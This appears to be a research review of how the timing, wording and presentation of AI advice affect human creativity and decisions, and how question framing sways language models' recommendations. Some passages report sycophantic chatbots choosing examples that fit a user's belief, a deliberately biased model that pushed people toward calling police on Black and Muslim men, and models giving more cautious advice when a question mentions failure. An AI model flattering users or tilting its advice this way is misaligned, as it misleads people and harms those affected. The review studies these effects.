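Qin and colleagues recommend delaying the model, but a larger experiment found that teams did better with early access. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 teams of three students in China designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as shoes and a map. Teams spent 15 minutes collecting ideas, 15 selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 on a final review. The researchers randomly varied when each team could use the language model DeepSeek V3.2. Four experts rated the proposals without knowing which teams had used it.

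| Access to the model | Written ideas before selection | Team's own ideas among them | Proposals submitted | Creativity rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While collecting ideas | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.88 |
| While selecting | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 4.52 |
| Throughout | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 4.87 |
| Never | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 4.39 |

Teams with early access wrote down fewer ideas of their own, as fixation would predict, but their proposals were better. They had five times as many ideas to choose from and discarded most of them. Teams with late access largely abandoned the ideas they already had. Only 5 percent of the text they submitted matched anything from the first stage, compared with 22 percent for teams without AI. They used 29 percent of their requests during selection to ask for new ideas, while teams with access throughout used 11 percent.

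Huang and colleagues argue that a team needs to have ideas before it compares its options and commits to a few. This doesn't contradict Qin and colleagues, whose participants all used GPT-4 before selecting anything. A team could write its own ideas, then use the model, then choose. But no team in the experiment had to work in that order, so we don't know whether the early-access teams would have done better by starting without the model.

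The advantage of early over late access was 0.36 points (p = 0.018), but the p-value rises to 0.086 or 0.107 under the strictest corrections for multiple comparisons. Early and late access also differed in more than timing, because the researchers instructed the model to produce as many ideas as possible in the first stage and to help refine them in the second. They also told teams that the number of proposals would count slightly, which may have encouraged late additions.

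Huang and colleagues had ten language models rate the same proposals. The ratings showed a benefit from access to AI but did not show an effect of its timing. A company that uses AI to judge its teams' ideas could therefore miss the effect of timing.

### Later work without the model

In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2025, first posted in 2024), Kumar, Jordan and colleagues studied what people can do after AI help is removed. In their first experiment, 460 people thought of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe, with two minutes for each. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and the rest had no AI. Everyone then played a video game for a minute and repeated the task with a new object and no help.

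The strategies did more harm than the ready-made ideas. People who had seen strategies were less original in the final round than people who had worked without AI (p = 0.009), and their ideas were more alike (p = 0.017). People who had seen ready-made ideas were not significantly less original afterwards than people who had worked without AI, and their ideas were no less varied. Simple fixation on examples doesn't explain this pattern, because the ready-made ideas should then have done the most harm.

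GPT-4o's ideas also had surprisingly little influence while people could see them. They scored 3.25 for originality on a five-point scale, nearly half a point more than the ideas participants submitted while seeing them. Many participants apparently preferred to come up with their own. People can also easily drop a suggestion about a tire when the next object is a bottle, but they can reuse a strategy, which may lead them to similar ideas each time. But Kumar and colleagues note that the strategies took more effort to read and apply, so tiredness could be part of the explanation.

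A language model's effect on creativity may also depend on how complex the task is. The review *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* describes evidence that a language model helped individuals on simple creative tasks by inspiring them, but made them less creative on complex ones by causing fixation.

In Kumar and colleagues' study, any help appeared five seconds into each round, so the study did not compare orders. *Think first, ChatGPT later* (Wong and Qiu, 2026) came closer, with 196 university students. Some improved a product on their own, some used ChatGPT freely, and some had to generate ideas before using ChatGPT to improve, develop and evaluate them. Those who used ChatGPT freely produced the most creative results. All the students then invented a product without ChatGPT, and those who had been made to generate ideas before using ChatGPT did better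 than both other groups.

Thinking first therefore hurt results on the first task and helped on the second. A firm that needs one good slogan today might let people use ChatGPT freely, but a design school probably should not. The benefit may not come from the order alone, since the guided students also learned a particular way of working with ChatGPT, while the students who used it freely mostly told it to produce the solution.

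### The model as first drafter or as critic

A writer can ask a model for a draft and edit it, or write the draft and ask it for criticism. In *Large Language Model in Creative Work*, Chen and Chan (2024) compared these approaches by having experts and nonexperts write advertisements. They ran the ads on social media and judged them by the number of clicks.

| Role of the model | Nonexperts | Experts |
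|---|---|---|
| Ghostwriter that produces most of the text | No significant benefit | Worse ads |
| Sounding board that comments on the person's text | Better ads | No benefit reported |

Chen and Chan attribute the harm from ghostwriting to anchoring on the model's text. That makes sense for experts, who could have written something better than the draft they started from. By the same reasoning, nonexperts should have gained from starting with a draft better than they could have written, but they did not gain significantly. Perhaps they couldn't tell which parts of the draft needed work. Feedback brought nonexperts' ads closer in content to those of experts.

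Clicks are a more realistic measure than ratings by other participants, though an ad can attract clicks without selling anything. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the ghostwriter came first and did more of the writing. Today's models write much better, so an expert may lose less by starting from a model's draft.

*Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) compared having the person lead the work on an idea with having the model lead. Ideas were about half a standard deviation better than those of people without AI, whether the model led and produced an idea in one step or the person led with the help of questions. But the person-led ideas were more varied, and people felt more strongly that those ideas were their own. In the follow-up experiment, ideas were also more varied when the model led over several rounds instead of one. Who leads may therefore matter more for variety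 than for the quality of a single idea.

### Better stories that resemble each other

A model can improve each person's work while making the group's work less varied. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories for young readers. Some wrote without AI, some could request one story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

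When writers had up to five ideas available, their stories scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which here meant suitability for readers and publication. Most of the gain went to writers who had scored low on a creativity test beforehand. Their stories improved by about 11 percent on both measures and matched those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing.

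But writers with access to GPT-4's ideas produced stories that were closer to the average of the other stories in their group. The increase in similarity was about a tenth of the full range found among stories written without AI. Readers liked the stories better, so an individual writer has no reason to mind the similarity, but a magazine choosing among 300 submissions has fewer distinct stories to choose from. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which everyone does what is best for themselves and the group ends up worse off.

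Some loss of variety may be avoidable. Kumar and colleagues found no significant increase in similarity between different people's ideas while GPT-4o's ideas were on the screen. Each participant saw seven ideas drawn at random from a pool of 20, so they did not all start from the same examples. Participants used few of the suggestions, which probably also helped.

Newer models may reduce the problem as well. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* found that AI-generated product ideas were more alike than human ones, but that this loss of variety was mostly smaller with newer models. It tested ideas from the models alone, not from people working with them. *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* found that creators who adopted AI image generators contributed more novel ideas than those who did not. Early adopters may already be more inventive, so this is weaker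 evidence than an experiment, but it suggests that AI need not narrow the range of ideas a community produces.

### When one answer is right

A doctor needs the right diagnosis to be among those she considers, and an unusual idea has no value to her in itself. Suppose her own list contains the right diagnosis in 80 percent of cases and the AI's list contains it in 85 percent. If their omissions are independent, the two lists together contain it in 97 percent of cases. If she reads the AI's list first and adds nothing, she considers the right diagnosis in only 85 percent. This favors making the lists separately, but we can't tell from experiments on stories and products how much seeing the AI's list shortens doctors' own lists.

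Kumar and colleagues' second experiment used problems with a right answer. 640 people looked for a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". GPT-4o gave some of them an answer and others a set of related words as hints. People who received answers did best while they had help. On later puzzles without help, people who had received hints solved 10.6 percentage points fewer than people who had never had AI (95 percent interval 2.7 to 18.6). Those who had received answers did not differ significantly from people who had never had AI. The experiment measured what people could do afterwards and did not test which order gave better answers. Unlike doctors, the participants also had no evidence to examine.

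The task in Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, is closer to planning. In ten workshops, 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. For a chatbot companion, teams with an AI tool listed 242 items and teams without it listed 163, and experts rated the AI-assisted items as more plausible and easier to apply. For a system that allocates donor kidneys, the figures were 138 and 98, but quality improved little, perhaps because the task required specialist knowledge. People tended to raise broader, longer-term risks, while the AI's suggestions mostly concerned what the model could do.

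The teams chose when to use the tool, so the workshops don't show which order works better. Participants generally wanted to develop their own ideas first, and turned to the AI when they were stuck or short of time. One participant said time pressure made team members less critical of the AI's output.

For diagnosis, the trial by Everett and colleagues comes closest to testing who should propose ideas first, since the human-first doctors named three possibilities before consulting the AI. But the AI saw their lists and often repeated them. A clearer trial would have doctors list diagnoses either before or after seeing a list the AI had made independently, and count how often the correct diagnosis appeared on either list. For planning, researchers could give teams past projects that failed and count how many teams identified the cause before being told it.

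## How the wording of advice changes what people do with it

Designers can present the same AI finding in several ways. If X-ray software estimates an 8 percent chance of a tumor, the doctor's screen could show that number, a flag for "possible tumor", or the instruction "order a CT scan". The number and the flag are descriptive advice, which gives information about the case, while the instruction is prescriptive advice, which names an action.

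### Instructions and flags in mental health emergencies

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested the two styles on 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Each participant read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. They were supposed to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether he was African-American or Caucasian, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim.

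One group of each type worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early language model, along with the summary. One version of the model suggested calling the police equally often whatever the man's race or religion. The researchers had used only 2,000 short sentences to train another version to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants saw the advice worded as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), and others saw it worded as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favored medical help, no flag appeared. Each of the ten groups had 79 to 114 people.

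The table shows how race and religion affected the odds of calling the police. A value of 1 means no effect. An odds ratio of 1.54 means that a clinician who would call the police for 40 percent of Caucasian men would call them for about 51 percent of African-American men.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased instructions | Biased flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
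| Clinicians: Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four ratios for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Medical experience gave little protection. Adam and colleagues did not directly compare instructions with flags in these estimates, but a rough calculation from their confidence intervals suggests a clear difference for religion and a less certain one for race.

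Flags prevented the bias largely because people gave them less attention. The next table shows how much a suggestion to call the police raised the odds that participants did so.

| Odds ratio for following the AI | Unbiased instruction | Unbiased flag | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 1.57 | 2.82 | 0.87 |
| Non-experts | 2.87 | 1.18 | 3.82 | 0.99 |

Flags from either model had no detectable effect on non-experts. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have found the biased model unreasonable because it called for the police so often. That would suggest better judgment, but the difference between 1.57 and 0.87 is only borderline significant by the same rough calculation.

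A hospital that replaces instructions with flags therefore gives up some of a good model's influence to protect itself against a bad one. The experiment cannot show whether this is worthwhile, because the researchers did not score decisions as right or wrong. It also had no human-first group, so it did not test whether answering before seeing the instruction would protect participants too.

Adding detail to advice can make people more likely to follow it, even when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), one group saw only an AI's overall advice, while another also saw explanations and separate advice for each type of data. The group that saw more detail followed correct advice more often (77.4 percent of the time, versus 67.8 percent) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 percent, versus 43.8 percent). The AI was right in 75 percent of cases, so the gain outweighed the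 loss. If the changes in behavior were the same, the extra detail would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 47 percent of the time.

### Why going against a recommendation can feel like a loss

An instruction might influence people more than a flag because people think an instruction conveys more certainty. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) proposes another explanation, in which the recommended action becomes a reference point, so a mistake made against the recommendation feels worse than the same mistake made with no recommendation.

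Suppose the doctor has to choose between ordering a CT scan and sending a patient home. After considering the film, the patient and the AI's finding, she puts the chance of a tumor at p. An unnecessary scan has a cost of S and a missed tumor a cost of M. Without a recommendation, she should send him home if the expected cost of a missed tumor, pM, is no greater than that of an unnecessary scan, (1 − p)S. In terms of odds, the condition is

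p / (1 − p) ≤ S / M

If missing a tumor is nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan, a scan is justified when the chance of a tumor is above 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9.

Now suppose the software recommends the scan. The doctor compares sending the patient home with what would have happened if she had followed the advice. If he is healthy, she gains S by sparing him the scan. If he has a tumor, she loses M. People tend to give losses more weight than equal gains, which psychologists call loss aversion, so the theory multiplies the loss by a factor λ greater than 1. She now sends him home only if

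p / (1 − p) ≤ S / (λM)

If the software recommends sending him home, an unnecessary scan counts as the loss instead, and the limit rises to λS / M. With λ = 2, the wording has the following effect.

| What the software recommends | The doctor orders a scan if she puts the chance of a tumor above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| A scan | 5.3% |
| No scan | 18.2% |

A doctor who puts a patient's risk at 8 percent would send the patient home if the software made no recommendation, but would order a scan if the software recommended one. The recommendation makes her too cautious without changing her estimate of the risk.

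The formula also predicts too little caution after reassuring advice, with an equally large shift in the odds. McLaughlin and Spiess concentrate on excessive caution because the added loss is greater when the error is more serious. Institutions can strengthen this effect. A doctor who misses a tumor against the software's advice may face a malpractice suit, while an unnecessary scan rarely causes much trouble.

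The theory implies that a recommendation can be worse than none if the doctor has much more information than the AI, because it discourages her from using that information. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest recommending the cautious action less often and having the software return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. Showing only a risk score may not solve the problem, since doctors can read a high score as a recommendation to test. They argue that it is sometimes better to withhold intermediate scores, even though this removes information. Dai and Singh also found that some patients in the middle were better off without AI, but their model assumed anchoring.

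McLaughlin and Spiess do not model a doctor who has already recorded her own answer. That answer might become the reference point, which would give her another reason to keep it.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

A good test of the theory would add a recommendation without changing the information behind it. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a policy change in Kentucky's courts that came close to this test. A points-based tool already rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. In June 2011, a new law added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges could override it by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

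Albright analyzed about 131,000 cases, using high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, as the comparison group. Release without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law also required judges to consider the risk ratings, which may explain part of this increase, although Albright estimates that judges had already used the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. This increase was only about 5 or 6 percentage points because lenient decisions were rare near the cutoff.

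The recommendation changed judges' decisions even though they already had the ratings, so it probably did more than inform them. Albright argues that it reduced their liability. If a released defendant committed a crime, the judge could point out that the decision had followed the recommendation. This explanation resembles McLaughlin and Spiess's theory, but it depends on fear of blame and doesn't require loss aversion. The recommendation also came from the state legislature, and judges might give less weight to a software company's advice.

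Judges' behavior before elections also suggests that blame matters. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct changed little. But judges who became harsher before elections would also detain more of these defendants, whatever the algorithm recommended.

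Following a recommendation more often may sometimes improve decisions. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, published by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule it. They overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of those to detain high-risk ones. So judges can be quite willing to go against cautious advice, and wording that made them more reluctant to do so might have improved their decisions.

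People can also reject good advice because they worry about how a decision looks. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants knew that an AI was 85 percent accurate. Those with a reason to worry about their image followed it 4.5 percentage points less often. Their accuracy fell by 2.7 points because they replaced its answers with their own, which were right only about 25 percent of the time. People may hesitate either to contradict an AI or to agree with it, depending on which they expect others to criticize.

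### "Confirm" and "modify" buttons

A default is an option that takes effect unless the person chooses another. When a screen shows a completed rating above the buttons "confirm" and "modify", as RisCanvi's does, the AI's answer works much like a default. The official has to press a button either way, but modifying the rating starts a new task when confirming it would have ended the work. The word "modify" also presents any other answer as a change to an existing rating.

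Small changes to the screen can make disagreeing easier or harder.

| What the screen shows | If the person does nothing | What disagreeing takes |
|---|---|---|
| An empty field next to the AI's advice | No answer goes in | Entering an answer, as for agreement |
| The AI's advice with "accept" and "reject" | No action follows | One click, then perhaps another choice |
| A completed rating with "confirm" and "modify" | The case stays open | Choosing a new rating, perhaps with a reason |
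| A notice that the system has already acted | The AI's choice takes effect | Finding and canceling the action |

Mock-ups in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* show how differently the same advice can be presented. In one, a clinician accepts or rejects a recommended change of intravenous fluid. In the other, the software has already ordered the new fluid, and the clinician has to cancel the order to reject the change.

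*Beyond Standard Defaults* gives two main reasons why people keep defaults. People are loss averse and use the default as their reference point, and keeping it saves them the effort of gathering information and comparing alternatives.

The effect can be large. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* includes data from people playing a game in which they chose between baskets of prizes and could spend points to see how many prizes of each type a basket held. Without a default, they chose one particular basket 51 percent of the time. When the game offered that basket as the default, 88 percent accepted it. The default basket had the most prizes, and accepting it saved the points needed to look further, so the increase is not simply a bias.

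Defaults vary in their effect. *Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis of 447 attempts to influence choices, in which the 223 that used defaults had an average effect indistinguishable from zero. In the criminal-case experiments by Agudo and colleagues, participants could also confirm or modify the AI's rating, but few confirmed it when it was wrong, probably because the evidence was clear. Defaults probably have more influence on people who have no firm opinion.

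Writers seem to need much weaker reasons to accept an AI's text than to write the same text themselves. Accepting was the easiest thing to do, and most participants interviewed for *Reactive Writers* (2026) recalled keeping suggestions because they broadly agreed with them. Some recalled keeping text because it did not contradict what they had planned to say.

Many systems ask for a reason only when the user disagrees, which makes agreeing quicker. Designers could even out the effort by asking for a reason either way. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), 65 students had to write a short reason for accepting or rejecting each AI writing suggestion. But this would not remove the worry about blame. Kentucky's judges needed only a few words to override a recommendation, and the recommendations still changed their decisions.

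### Error rates, success rates and warnings

Designers can also change how they describe the AI itself. "20 percent wrong" and "80 percent correct" mean the same thing, but the first might make people more careful. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this in an experiment with 175 university students.

The students classified images of fictitious tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. They could see an AI's recommendation for the first 60 images but not for the last 25. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, always on samples with 40 percent dark cells and 60 percent light ones. Before starting, some students read that 20 percent of its recommendations were wrong, some read that 80 percent were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy.

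In two further experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, Vicente and Matute replaced the percentages with a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table gives the error rates on the kind of sample that the AI got wrong.

| What participants read | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
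| Experiment 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that advice should emphasize the error rate. Average results were better with that wording, but they did not differ significantly from those with the positive wording. The clearest difference was between "20 percent wrong" and no accuracy information, in the second half of the AI-assisted trials. That comparison tests whether accuracy information helps, not which wording works better. Vicente and Matute also cite an earlier study by Kim and Song, which found that accuracy information made people less likely to accept an AI's advice, with no difference between the positive and negative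 wordings.

The general warning reduced errors in the second experiment, but in the third it had no detectable effect while the AI was on. During that phase, warned participants were eight times as likely to misclassify these samples as people who had never had the AI. After the AI was turned off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that never had it, but the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning helped people avoid learning the AI's bias. This evidence is weak too, because the warned and unwarned groups still did not differ significantly from each other.

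These experiments also provide little evidence on whether warnings make people reject good advice, because people can do this task almost perfectly alone and hardly needed the AI's correct recommendations. A warning could do more harm in a difficult task. Vicente and Matute mention a study in which a warning about bias reduced people's trust in a fair model.

People can't tell from an overall error rate which recommendations to doubt. In the first experiment, students who received no accuracy information estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent, close to the true 17 percent, yet they made the most errors. A specific warning, such as "This system often misclassifies samples with slightly more light cells than dark," would have been more useful because it could help people distinguish right advice from wrong. A general warning may only make them less willing to follow any of the advice.

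### Who makes the value judgment

The decision to order a scan depends on both the chance of a tumor and a judgment about how many unnecessary scans are worth accepting to find one more tumor. If the software shows only the chance, the doctor can weigh the risks with the patient, but an instruction to order a scan already includes that judgment.

Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, argues that the difference between recommending an action and describing a situation affects whether the decision really belongs to the person who makes it. In one example, a recruiter named Susan follows software that ranks job applicants. She does not know how it weighs experience against education, or whether it gives any weight to diversity. She may be accountable for the hire, but even if the software made no factual errors, the choice reflects values she never examined or accepted. Descriptive advice seems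 to avoid this problem. If software classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor and patient still have to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone.

Zeiser replies that descriptions contain value judgments too. Developers decide what the system should detect, which data to collect and what counts as treating groups fairly. Users may know nothing about these choices. For example, Adam and colleagues' flag for "risk of violence" leaves the decision to the participant, but someone has to set the level of risk at which it appears. Raising that level makes fewer callers look dangerous but hides risks that some people would want to know about.

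Kentucky's tool gave defendants up to 24 points, and the state recommended release without money bail for anyone below 14, which covered 90 percent of cases. Judges had previously released defendants on those terms in only 32 percent of cases. Albright calculates that a cutoff of 4 would have matched their existing practice. Both cutoffs are compatible with the same predictions, so choosing between them meant deciding how many people to release.

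Leaving that decision to the person using the system isn't always better. A legislature may have a stronger claim than an individual judge to decide how lenient bail should be, and defendants have reason to want similar treatment from different judges. But patients differ in how willing they are to accept an unnecessary scan, which is a good reason not to fix one threshold for everyone. Zeiser suggests that systems could make the values built into them clear enough for users to accept or reject, or let users adjust those values. For the X-ray software, that could mean showing the 8 percent chance alongside the threshold for recommending a scan, and letting the doctor change the threshold after talking to the patient.

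## How the wording of a question changes the AI's advice

A patient offered a new drug might ask a chatbot how effective the drug is or how ineffective it is. The same facts answer both questions. If the model's answer leans the same way as the question, the patient may take it as support from a second source, even though their own wording caused the lean. This can happen even if the patient never states an opinion, so it is harder to notice than a model agreeing with an opinion the user has stated.

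### From belief to question to answer

A person's belief influences their question, the question influences the AI's answer, and the answer strengthens the belief. Researchers have tested each part of this loop, but mostly in separate experiments.

People's beliefs weakly influence how they word their questions. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, asked 768 people for their views on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Depending on the topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, and the lean correlated with the person's belief at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was 0.34 among 713 people who picked a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8 percent of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they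 believed.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether the wording of a question changes a language model's answer. They gave eight models summaries of clinical trials and asked positively and negatively worded questions about the same treatment. Another model judged what each answer concluded. Two answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.0 percent for answers to a positive and a negative question. The effect of wording was statistically significant but much smaller than the models' inconsistency when answering the same question.

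Some of these pairs differed in more than wording, since hearing that a drug worked for a friend is different evidence from hearing that it failed. But the simple pair "how effective" and "how ineffective" showed the largest effect. In four-turn conversations in which the simulated patient kept pushing one view, the gap grew to almost 8 points (78.4 against 70.7 percent).

The AI's answers then change people's beliefs. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's reply to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The two groups' beliefs about gas prices, crime and nuclear energy ended up about half a standard deviation apart, in the direction of the query, even though the replies acknowledged the other side.

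Leung and Urminsky also tested how people's beliefs carry through their search terms to what they believe afterwards, by having them search Google for the health effects of caffeine. Among people who used their own search terms, each extra point of belief before the search predicted 0.64 extra points after it. When everyone used the same balanced term, this fell to 0.55. Wording therefore helped beliefs persist, but most of the persistence had other causes.

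People can become overconfident this way even when they reason well. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths consider someone who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. This works if the evidence comes from the world. But if a chatbot picks examples to fit the person's hypothesis, the examples will fit whether or not the hypothesis is true. Someone who doesn't know the examples were chosen this way grows more confident with each one but gets no closer to the truth.

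In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three had to be even. They stated a guess, and GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence. With the ordinary chatbot, 5.9 percent found the rule, compared with 29.5 percent when the sequences came from a fixed random list. But these participants told the model their guess outright, so we can only infer that people also count an answer as separate support when only their wording has influenced it. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of self-diagnosis with AI, gives some reason to expect this, because people favor their existing beliefs more strongly when the evidence is ambiguous and the source seems credible.

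### A 60 percent chance of success or a 40 percent chance of failure

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, isolated the effect of wording by stating the same probability in two ways. They wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal disputes. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60 percent chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40 percent chance that it will not. Both versions end with the question of what the user should do.

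Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" to gain, loss and neutral versions of every scenario at four probability levels. In 6,644 cases, a model gave valid answers to all three versions of a scenario at the same probability level. The model's recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 2,153 of those cases (32.41 percent).

| Change from the gain version to the loss version | Groups |
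|---|---|
| "Uncertain" to "no" | 1,301 |
| "Yes" to "uncertain" | 681 |
| Other changes to or from "uncertain" | 129 |
| Between "yes" and "no" | 42 |

About 98 percent of the changes involved "uncertain", and in at least 92 percent, the advice was more cautious when the question mentioned failure. Counting only reversals between "yes" and "no" would have shown an effect in just 0.63 percent of groups. But the difference between "uncertain" and "no" may decide whether a user invests.

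Models sometimes change their answers even when the question stays the same, so Zhang and colleagues ran a second test with three of the models. They rewrote 32 scenarios in a conversational style and asked each version three times. Answers disagreed in 7.12 percent of comparisons when the wording was the same and in 34.32 percent when it was opposite. The wording therefore accounted for roughly four-fifths of the disagreement between answers to opposite wordings.

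They then put the probability in a standard form that gives both sides: a 60 percent chance that the action will lead to a positive outcome and a 40 percent chance that it will not. When they compared the first gain answer with the first loss answer, the second with the second and so on, the share of answers that changed fell from 34.20 to 6.68 percent. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced it only to 22.83 percent.

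The standard form turns both versions of the question into the same sentence, so the model receives identical text, and the remaining 6.68 percent is about what repeated runs would produce. This doesn't make the model any less sensitive to wording. The result also doesn't show whether the advice improves, because most of the scenarios have no right answer. They don't specify how bad failure would be or how much risk the user can accept.

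For the same reason, some of the original changes may be defensible. A user who mentions the chance of failure may be worried about it, and a good human advisor might respond with more caution. But a user may also have just copied the failure rate from a leaflet, which expresses no worry, and the model can't tell these cases apart.

### Letting the model read more

A model with more facts about the options might depend less on how the question describes them. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this with scenarios like the classic disease problem. In each, 600 people or other units were at risk. A safe option saved a third of them for certain, and a gamble saved either all or none. Before choosing, the models could open at most two, three or four of seven cards with details such as costs, timing and the worst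 case.

The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option when the scenario described what would be saved instead of what would be lost.

| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
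| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Cards reduced the gap in 17 of 18 cases, but the researchers could be confident in only two that it was below 10 points, their limit for a gap that matters little in practice. For Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini, the gap grew again as the models read more.

Even where the gap shrank, the models may not have become less sensitive to wording. Most of the cards contained reasons against the gamble. Models already chose the safe option almost every time when the question described gains, so a push toward safety could change only their answers to the loss versions, which would narrow the gap by itself. The prompt without cards also had a different format, which may have affected the answers.

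For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the remaining gap came from the disease scenario. Without it, their gaps were at most 3 points at every card limit. The two versions of that scenario may not be exact equivalents, because one mentions only the 200 people who are saved and the other says 400 will die. The models' training data may also have included the famous original scenario.

Chandramouli and Gernand gave the same cards to 198 students. When students opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios. When they opened more, there was no clear difference. But the students decided how many cards to open, and they saw the gain scenarios first, on different topics from the loss scenarios, so the comparison can't show that information protects people from framing better than it protects models.

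### When the choice stays the same but the probability moves

Some AI systems give other software a choice and a probability instead of writing advice for a person. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Jev, on a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble, worded either as gains or as losses.

Jev chose the certain option almost as often in the loss version (97 percent of the time) as in the gain version (100 percent). But the probability it assigned to the gamble was about 34 points higher in the loss version, having risen from roughly 5 percent to 40 percent when calculated from the confidence scores.

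Such a shift matters if software acts on the probability. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer service system that handles a request automatically when the model is at least 80 percent sure and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83 to 77 percent leaves the preferred answer unchanged but sends the request to a person. The policy that worked best for Agarwal and colleagues automated only the cases where the AI was confident, so it would have the same weakness if that confidence depended on wording.

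The direction of the effect also varied. In an edited version of the scenario, the loss wording lowered the gamble's probability by about 11 points, and Jev chose the certain option every time. The study shows that the probability can shift a lot without changing the choice, but it can't show how often this happens because it tested only one original and one edited scenario.

### Why reasoning models looked insensitive in another study

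*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models on choices between gambles and found that they fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems such as mathematics, were largely insensitive to whether a choice involved gains or losses. Conversational models were highly sensitive to this difference, more so than the people in a matching experiment.

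This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both reasoning models, each changed their recommendation in about a third of groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive, so differences between models can't fully explain the conflict.

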